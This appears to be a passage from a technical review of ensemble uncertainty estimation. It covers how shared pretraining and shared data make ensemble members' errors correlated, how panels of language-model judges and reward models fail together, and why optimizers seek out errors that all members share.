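Blending the weights of two fine-tuned copies produced networks that worked about as well as the copies themselves. Researchers describe such copies as lying in the same basin, a connected region of weight settings with low error. Blending two networks trained from scratch gave much worse results, even when both had started from identical random weights. So in these experiments, two networks with the same starting weights ended up in the same basin only when pretraining had already moved those weights into it.

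Staying in one basin limits how much an ensemble can gain. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared an ensemble of five networks that started from the same pretrained model with an ensemble of five that started from separately pretrained models. On photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the ensemble with a shared starting model was 62.2% accurate, and the one with separate starting models was 64.7% accurate. The difference was about one percentage point on a dataset with 100 classes and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

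The team tried to close the gap by training the copies with larger steps or for longer, which moved them further apart. This helped at first, but once the copies left the basin, they lost the benefits of pretraining and the ensemble got worse. The best variant reached 64.2% on the scene photographs. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) had already reported that separate pretraining is a better source of variety than fine-tuning when the task has few examples. However, accuracy on familiar images is only indirect evidence of how ensembles behave on novel ones.

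### Reward models built on one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, asked whether disagreement between ensemble members could reduce the number of human judgements that a reward model needs. They used a dataset in which people had compared two summaries of the same text, mostly Reddit posts. They built each ensemble member by adding a new last layer to a copy of the same pretrained language model and fine-tuning all the weights. To add variety, they used a form of bootstrapping that left each comparison out of a member's training data with 50% probability.

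In the active learning test, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and chose one to learn from, until it had 4,096. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Neither were two other selection rules, one based on the confidence of the predictions and the other on the scores of a randomly chosen member.

This could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a smaller set of comparisons labelled by this model, which let them calculate the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant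 difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated overall, but disagreement between members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared base model was the cause. They conjectured a trade-off in which a reward model must stay close to the base model to benefit from pretraining, but members that all stay close to it can't differ much. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues later found the same trade-off in image classifiers.

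Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the members of every ensemble started from the same pretrained model. They note that they studied only one task, summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat. An earlier study by Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement helped in about three quarters of its simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, but those tasks differed from summarization in many other ways. The test also can't detect errors that the ensemble shares with the oracle.

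Gleave and Irving also speculated that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, since the correlation had risen with ensemble size. This seems optimistic, because extra members only make the estimate of the individual errors more precise. A better test would compare finetune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, whose base models come from separate pretraining runs. Other researchers have since done this with reward models.

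### Five pretrained models with one architecture

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the base model from that of the architecture. It audits medical image segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. It scores each image by how well the marked area overlaps with the correct one, and calculates how strongly two models' scores are correlated across images.

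The team took 11 publicly available pretrained models, froze them and trained four small prediction heads on each from different random seeds. Five of the models had similar architectures (ViT-B) but different pretraining. The table compares these five with each other and with the full set.

| Structure to mark | Heads on the same ViT-B model | ViT-B models with different pretraining | Different models in the full set |
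|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the colon | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Left chamber of the heart | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Brain tumours | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Optic cup in the eye | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc in the eye | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

For the two eye structures, models with the same architecture but different pretraining were hardly more alike than models in general. Heads on one base model failed on almost the same set of images and also tended to get the same pixels wrong. The eye images are the most relevant to unfamiliar inputs because the test photographs came from a different source than the training ones, but there were only 95 test photographs.

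The near-perfect correlations are not very surprising, because a head this simple is close to a logistic regression on fixed features, which has a single best solution. The four seeds therefore had little opportunity to produce different results, so Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole networks. For the optic cup, the average correlation stayed at about 0.87 between models with a common base, a group that also includes pairs from two models in the same release. For all other pairs, it rose from 0.31 to between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the learning rate. The effective number of members in an ensemble of four different models fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. Fine-tuning on the same images apparently made models with different bases make more similar errors.

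Networks can also share failures without pretraining. In a control experiment, the team trained two architectures from scratch with eight seeds each. Pairs with the same architecture were more strongly correlated than mixed pairs, by 0.133 for the heart chamber and 0.317 for the optic cup. Subtracting these figures from the gaps for pretrained models would not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the control used only two architectures and two tasks.

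Choi and colleagues say that their comparisons can't separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data, common ancestry, image preprocessing and training method. The audit also doesn't show how much variety an ensemble would gain from repeating the same pretraining with a new seed, because its five ViT-B models differed in pretraining data and method as well as random seed.

### One hundred copies of BERT

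The strongest evidence against Gleave and Irving's conjecture comes from an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one BERT model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

On familiar sentence pairs, all 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. They were all wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs, although some of these pairs arguably had incorrect labels. If the copies had failed independently, there would almost certainly have been no pair that all of them got wrong.

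The novel pairs were designed to expose a shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a network that uses the shortcut answers yes. The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of pair for which the correct answer is no. The last column uses Eckhardt and Lee's inequality and the average failure rate to estimate how often five copies would all be wrong.

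| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average accuracy | Five copies all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | at least 35% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | at least 7% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | at least 14% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | at least 5% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% | at least 95% |

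On the first four kinds, the results varied enormously with the seed, so an ensemble's members would often disagree. On passives, nearly every copy answered yes almost every time, whether or not yes was correct. For example, they wrongly answered that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers." A user would therefore see almost no disagreement on passives, even when the answers were wrong.

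Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the weights of the same 100 networks. Blending copies that did well on the shortcut test with copies that did badly raised the error on ordinary sentence pairs, but blends within either group worked well. The copies had therefore settled in two basins, unlike Neyshabur's image networks. Copies in the smaller basin tended to ignore word order, while those in the larger one relied on shortcuts involving sentence structure. In the related task of recognizing duplicate questions, networks near the boundary between basins sometimes moved to the larger one later in training, but those well inside a basin stayed there.

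Two basins make disagreement possible but don't guarantee it. Five copies could all end up in the larger basin and share its shortcuts.

### When does a common base leave room to disagree?

McCoy and colleagues suggest that several strategies fit the training data equally well, so a network adopts one of them by chance. This would explain how copies of the same pretrained model can still disagree after fine-tuning. However, every copy makes the same error if the pretrained features lack the information needed for each strategy, or if the fine-tuning data consistently favour a shortcut.

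The BERT experiment doesn't show whether the models failed on passives because BERT's features represent them badly or because the fine-tuning data contained too few passives that contradict the shortcut. Fine-tuning the 25 separately pretrained BERTs on the same data would help to tell. If they also all failed, the particular pretraining run could not be the cause, though the architecture and the data still could. McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. Sellam and colleagues cite a study by D'Amour and colleagues that found substantial differences on tests of this kind between separately pretrained networks with the same architecture.

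Members can also have a common origin without sharing any weights. In distillation, small networks learn to imitate the predictions of a large one. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that, unless the small networks learned from different data, their predictions all converged on the large model's and disagreement almost vanished, even with different random initializations. This would be expected if training determines the predictions so completely that the initialization no longer matters.

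*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds that disagreement among ensemble members falls along a power law as they share a larger fraction of their training before separating. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share nearly all of their training. The paper describes this as a limit on ensembles that use LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged.

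### More pretraining and larger models

Members with separately pretrained bases also agree on most inputs, and more pretraining makes them agree more, up to a point. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the label of an unlabelled row without further training. The networks learn to do this from many artificial tables. Each member had its own random initialization and its own tables, but the same generator produced all the tables.

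The team measured how often two members chose different labels on 30 real datasets. Disagreement fell quickly until each member had seen about 10,000 artificial tables, then levelled off, falling only from 9.1% to 7.6% in one family of networks and from 6.7% to 3.7% in another. The error caused by having too few artificial tables kept falling, roughly in inverse proportion to their number. Making the networks six times larger reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

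Hülskamp and colleagues infer that larger networks differ from smaller ones mainly in having less shared error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* similarly reports that disagreement shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the error that comes from their limited size. This is more encouraging than Kirsch's result for wide classifiers, whose disagreement fell while their accuracy hardly changed. If the pattern holds, disagreement captures a larger share of the uncertainty as models grow, provided that developers pretrain the members separately.

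Separate pretraining also worked better than less compute-intensive ways of producing variety. On tables within the range of sizes used in pretraining, averaging separately pretrained networks improved a standard score by 1.7% to 3.1% over a typical member, while averaging variants sampled around one pretrained solution improved it by 0.2% to 2.5%. On larger tables, the separately pretrained ensembles still gained 1.8% to 2.8%, but the sampled variants gave no benefit, however many the team used.

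Median disagreement among eight full-size networks was also about four times higher on datasets unlike the artificial tables than on datasets within their range. The median share of rows on which two networks chose different labels was 2.2% on the unlike datasets and 1.0% on those within range, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of this measures the error that the networks share. To measure it, the researchers needed tables simple enough that they could calculate a nearly ideal prediction by other means. A single network came very close to that prediction on tables like those in its pretraining. When the researchers stretched the inputs to between 1.5 and 3 times their usual range, the network's error grew as the range widened on all but the smallest tables.

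## Do models from different developers still fail together?

A user could build an ensemble from several companies' models, which have no pretrained weights in common and often differ in design. The models would probably still share much of their training data, because developers of language models all draw on the public internet, and developers of interatomic potentials often use the same public databases.

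### How shared data leads to shared errors

If a dataset has no examples of some kind of input, every model trained on it has to extrapolate from the same neighbouring examples, whatever its architecture.

Errors in the labels do more direct damage, because training teaches a model to reproduce them. In *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) released 118 million quantum-mechanical calculations for inorganic materials. Every calculation started with the atoms' magnetic moments aligned, although in some materials a different arrangement has lower energy. For 423 compounds, the team compared energies calculated this way with those in an older database. The two sets of energies differed by 13.5 millielectronvolts per atom on average, and most differences above 50 millielectronvolts involved magnetic compounds. Models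 trained on the new dataset usually predict the energy of the aligned arrangement, even where it isn't the lowest. An ensemble of such models would agree on the wrong value, and testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset would not expose the error, because the test labels contain it too.

A dataset can also contain a pattern that holds for its own examples but not in general. One such pattern led BERT copies to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. Models with different architectures can learn the same pattern if it lowers each model's training error.

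### Why resampling cannot fill a gap

Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the dataset. This can reveal when a prediction depends on very few examples. If only one training example shows a certain kind of protein, about 37% of the members are trained without it, and their predictions may differ from the rest. But if the dataset has no such example, neither does any sample, so all members lack the same information.

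Cohen and colleagues calculated how much new data it takes to make a gap unlikely. Suppose that a rare group makes up a fraction $p$ of the population. The chance that a random sample of $n$ examples contains no member of the group is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If a group makes up one in a thousand examples, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 13,800. In general, reducing the chance of joint failure to $\gamma$ can require on the order of $\log(1/\gamma)$ times as much data.

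This limit applies even to models deliberately designed to differ. In the proof, one input has the label 1 and all others have the label 0. If the training sample misses that input, all its labels are 0. A model that must be accurate overall can predict 1 for only a few inputs, and even together the models predict 1 for too few of the unseen inputs to reliably include the special one. With probability at least one half, they all get that input wrong.

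Training each model on its own independent sample reduces shared failures, because the models fail independently on any given input. Splitting a fixed dataset can also help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, two models trained on separate halves fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails. The improvement is a logarithmic factor, and the proof assumes that some model of the chosen type would classify every input correctly.

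The theory also assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the training data. An optimizer may propose designs of a kind that never occurs in that population. Then $p = 0$ and $(1-p)^n = 1$ for any $n$, so more data from that population would never include such designs.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong. They then used regression to estimate how this rate varies with the models' characteristics.

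| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

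On Helm, how often two models agreed on wrong answers depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company. Some models from different companies made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

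These percentages leave out how often both models err, so they are not error correlations. The chance rates also treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two unrelated models may often choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a different baseline for each question, estimated from how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer. This helps to identify pairs that are unusually alike, but it is unsuitable for judging whether an ensemble will be wrong, because it subtracts the shared errors that plausible wrong options cause.

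### Panels of judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine such judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

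The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of members was 2.18. If the judges had erred independently at their actual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's figures imply that they all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these questions and were split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. A user could therefore have noticed a problem from the judges' disagreement on only those 22. The judges were unanimous on 319 questions in total, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong.

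More recent models are more accurate, but their errors are more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight judges had an average accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20.

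Adding weak judges to strong ones made the panel more independent and slightly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five smaller judges raised this to 3.83 independent judges and 91.5% accuracy. But a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was more accurate than either, at 93.3%.

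### Are models from one family more alike?

Studies disagree about whether choosing models from different families helps. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) from eight families. Errors were clearly more alike within families than across them, and by one measure the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent ones.

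Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to make Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities that are hard to determine exactly. They measured errors in powers of ten, so a guess of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. Across 529 questions, the average errors of two different models typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

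| Study | Error correlation within a family or provider | Error correlation across families or providers |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Bugaud, 17 vision-language models | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 15 small models | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The conflict may come partly from what counts as a family. Five of Bugaud's 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, and three of those are fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Those three would make similar errors for the same reasons as members of any other finetune ensemble. Kohli's panel included only two pairs from the same family, which is too few to settle the matter, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini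 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Avoiding closely related models is sensible, but having different developers is weak evidence that models make independent errors.

In the Fermi study, mixing models reduced error modestly. Mixtures of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of one of them, while repeating one model 30 times typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of its best model.

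All 15 models also tended to overestimate quantities below about a million and underestimate larger ones. This resembles the way networks with many inputs revert to a constant. A sensible estimator would also do this when uncertain, because a cautious guess is closer to typical values than an extreme true value is. The tendency accounted for only about 17% of the variation in each model's average errors across questions.

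### Other reasons why errors coincide

Hard questions can make models err together even when the models have nothing else in common, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory describes. Kohli grouped questions by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the models' errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the open-weight judges did, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlations between frontier judges. Neither adjustment is conclusive, because a question that is easy for people, or no harder than usual for a small model, may still be hard for a large one.

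Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing those questions changed the average error across models by only 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main cause of the errors in their study.

The way researchers calculate errors can inflate the correlation too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three were practically one forecaster with some noise. But both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which makes them move together. If two models' forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation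 between their errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast})} .$$

Suppose that half the outcomes are yes and that each model's forecasts vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is then $0.25/(0.25+0.04) = 0.86$, higher than the figure Spiro found. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

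Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, identified two further artefacts. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill explains. Such groups might mean that the models lack the same knowledge. Across 24 language models, the largest pattern came from preferences for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern moved with the letters rather than the questions. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four arrangements, a marginal pattern remained, linked to that model and to two pairs of near-duplicates.

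The other artefact appears when a single model answers the whole test repeatedly. If all questions in one pass use the same random seed, or the same worked examples in the prompt, the answers to groups of questions are right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when each answer had its own seed.

Letter preferences could also distort the agreement rates from the leaderboards. If two models chose "A" 80% of the time regardless of the question, they would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the four-option questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Letter preferences can't explain the Fermi results, because those questions have no answer letters. Reversing the order of the labels in the prompt also barely changed Kohli's correlations.

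### Is the training data to blame?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training data. As Ali notes, architecture, family, scale and training data vary together. Spiro lists overlapping text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but can't separate them. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight judges, although both groups presumably learned from much of the same internet text. The groups' different average error rates, 11% and 34%, limit this correlation to about 0.49, which is still well above 0.07. Overlapping text alone would not easily explain this result. Frontier models must have something else in common, perhaps their similar ability or similar later training.

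Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired a standard image classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. Pairs that differed only in their random initialization had the fewest such images. The number grew with changes to training settings, architecture and training objective, and was largest for models trained on other datasets. One pair had accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% separately but 83.4% when combined. These results suggest that training on different data can make models' errors much less alike, but the pairs whose errors differed most usually had different training objectives too.

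### Further from the training data

Most of these benchmarks use ordinary exam questions, sentences and photographs, which are not far from the training data, so they don't measure how strongly errors are correlated on severely novel inputs. The results do show that developing models separately isn't enough to make their errors independent, even on familiar material where developers have worked hard to remove errors. Anyone who expects independent errors on novel inputs needs separate evidence for it.

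*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that all the AI weather models it tested underestimated extreme events more the further they went beyond the training range, though the degree varied by model. One training method nearly eliminated this error for heat but not for cold. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that AI weather and climate models also predict temperatures that are too low for today's climate, which is warmer than most of their training data.

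Shared data may not be the only cause. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that a model trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high could equally be 36 or a record 42 degrees, it predicts 39, which is too low if the record is set. For two AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, between 9% and 21% of record temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the range, compared with 39% to 45% for the leading physics-based system. A shared training objective can therefore make forecasts of extremes too mild in a way that looks like an effect of shared data, but it would not explain forecasts that are too low on average.

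Experiments with interatomic potentials come closest to isolating the effect of the training data. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three potentials of different designs, trained mostly on crystals near their lowest-energy arrangements. They simulated 1,000 other compounds at 1,000 kelvin to push the atoms away from those arrangements. Each potential systematically underestimated the forces for more than 90% of the compounds. The potentials also tended to underestimate the energy an ion needs to move through a crystal, with typical errors from 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. The three predictions would have differed somewhat, but their average would still have been too low. Because the error was regular, Deng and colleagues could remove much of it with a simple correction based on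 a single new quantum-mechanical calculation.

Barroso-Luque and colleagues then trained potentials of several designs on a new dataset that includes many arrangements far from the lowest energy. These potentials underestimated energies and forces much less or not at all. The dataset is also up to a hundred times larger than other public ones, but a further test suggests that the improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount. When the team fine-tuned the potentials on the older kind of data, some of the underestimation returned, even though the potentials had then seen more data in total. In one design, the error in vibration frequencies became worse than in a version trained only on the old data.

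## Why does optimization seek out the errors that members share?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the test inputs without looking at the ensemble's predictions. An optimizer instead chooses inputs for which the ensemble predicts a high value. A prediction can be high because the input is good or because the ensemble overrates it, and the prediction alone is not enough to tell which. Selected inputs therefore tend to be more overrated than typical ones. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

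### What the optimizer gains from each kind of error

Averaging over more members shrinks their individual errors but not the error they share. As members are added, an optimizer that maximizes the mean therefore gains less from inputs that only a few members overestimate, but just as much from inputs that they all overestimate. With five members, each with an error variance of 1, and an error correlation of 0.8, the mean has an error variance of 0.84, of which 0.80 is shared. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared error accounts for about 95% of the expected overestimate at the input the optimizer selects.

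Checking how much the members disagree on the input the optimizer chooses doesn't help much. If their individual errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the average of those errors is statistically independent of their spread. Choosing the input with the highest mean prediction therefore doesn't change the expected disagreement, so disagreement doesn't distinguish that input from any other.

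Two common remedies are to subtract the standard deviation of the members' predictions from their mean and to use the lowest prediction. In this invented example, five members predict the yields of three designs.

| Design | True yield | Five predictions | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Overrated by one member | 3 | 18, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
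| Overrated by all members | 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks both poor designs above the sound one. Either remedy moves the design that only one member overrates below the sound one, but the design that all members overrate still ranks first. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kolli, 2023) states that the minimum fails "if and only if every model in the ensemble overestimated the value". More precisely, the minimum exceeds the true value exactly when every member's prediction does, and the overrated design ranks first if its minimum is still higher than those of its competitors.

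The minimum can be slightly worse than the mean. If the individual errors are equally large on every input, taking the minimum adds some noise and lowers all scores by a similar amount, which doesn't affect the ranking. With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the error variance is 0.89 for the minimum and 0.84 for the mean. The minimum is useful when individual errors are much larger on some inputs than on others, as in the table.

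### How far can a search inflate the score?

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this effect for best-of-n selection with $K$ candidates, scored by the ensemble mean. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean on candidate $k$, and $v$ its variance. The winner's overstatement, the amount by which its score exceeds its true quality, can't be larger than the largest $z_k$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

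The first step replaces the largest exponential by the sum of them all, and the second uses an assumption about how often large errors occur. The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The bound leaves out any constant overestimate. It assumes that the remaining errors average zero over the candidates and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The candidates must come from a fixed distribution, but their errors don't have to be independent.

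The table shows the bound for 1,000 candidates when each member's error has variance 1. The bound is only an upper limit, so the last two columns give the expected results in one case, where true quality also has variance 1 and all quantities are normal and independent across candidates. In that case, the best of the 1,000 candidates has an expected true quality of 3.24.

| Ensemble | Error variance of the mean | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the winner |
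|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 3.72 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Infinitely many members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 3.32 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| Five independent members | 0.20 | 1.66 | 0.59 | 2.96 |

Infinitely many correlated members are far less useful than five independent ones. A slightly longer search also cancels their advantage over a single network, because with about 5,600 candidates the infinite ensemble's bound rises to the single network's 3.72. With five independent members, the bound would reach 3.72 only after $10^{15}$ candidates.

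Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss in true quality, relative to the best candidate in the search, by $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. In their simulations with normal errors, up to eight judges and up to 32 candidates, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound and the average loss was at most 12% of its bound. The bounds are therefore loose, and are mainly useful for showing how the risk depends on $v$ and $K$.

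Many optimizers use the scores of earlier candidates to propose the next ones. The bounds still hold if the error on the next candidate, given everything the search has seen so far, averages zero and satisfies the same condition on large errors. A search that moves steadily towards overrated inputs violates this, so Afrin and Shihab don't extend their guarantee to a policy that keeps training against its judges.

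### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models from three families to judge answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. They tested all 31 possible panels of these judges, from single models to the full set. For each problem, a small language model generated up to 32 candidate answers, and each panel selected one.

Combining judges made the scores much less inflated but improved the choices only a little. On 120 test problems, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the chosen answer's score by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

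The team compared the plain mean with five other rules, including the minimum, a penalty on disagreement and the judge that had done best on separate data. None chose correct answers clearly more often than the mean. The largest gain over the mean was 0.8 percentage points, or one problem in 120. Most of the alternatives also overstated the quality of their choices more than the mean did. The exception was a rule that weights judges by how their errors vary together.

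This test made it hard for any rule to outperform the others, because only 3% of the candidate answers were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct candidate. The result gives little reason to expect much improvement from a cleverer way of combining the same five scores, though it doesn't prove that the rules are equivalent.

An earlier audit by the same team used a held-out reward model as the standard of quality. With 32 candidates, moving from one judge to a panel of four reduced overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for another, but reduced the loss in quality relative to the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. The panel also included judges from other families, so the number of judges may not be the only reason for the improvement.

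### Designs that leave the dataset

An optimizer that designs proteins or robots usually follows the gradient of the surrogate's prediction rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each member's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the true value, the shared error and the member's individual error. Averaging across members largely cancels the gradients of the individual errors. Every step therefore combines real improvement with growing shared error, and the predictions don't show how much each contributes.

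The search can't simply stay near the data, because the best designs usually lie elsewhere. *Design-Bench* (2022), a widely used set of test problems, compares the resulting overrated designs to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. In their review of offline optimization, Kim and colleagues call this exploitation of the surrogate's errors "objective hacking". They add that it's hard to decide when to stop, because there are no true values to show that further steps have begun to make the design worse.

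Kolli tested ensembles on five Design-Bench problems. Each ensemble had six networks of the same architecture, trained on different subsets of the data. Kolli started from the 128 best known designs, took 200 gradient steps from each, and then looked up, simulated or estimated the true quality of the resulting designs. The table gives the median scores, scaled so that 0 is the worst value in the full dataset and 1 is the best.

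| Problem | Single network | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Conflict-averse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.811 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.568 | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| Molecules | 0.740 | 0.770 | 0.685 | 0.768 |
| Robot controller | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.629 |
| Robot body | 0.415 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.704 |

Using the ensemble mean improved the typical design considerably on two problems and made little difference on the other three. Neither the minimum nor the conflict-averse gradient was consistently better than the mean, and Kolli gives no error bars for the smaller differences.

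The conflict-averse method looks for a step close to the average gradient that improves the least improved member as much as possible. This prevents a few members from dominating the search. But the slope of the shared error is the same for all members, so it creates no conflict between their gradients, and the method follows it as it would a real improvement.

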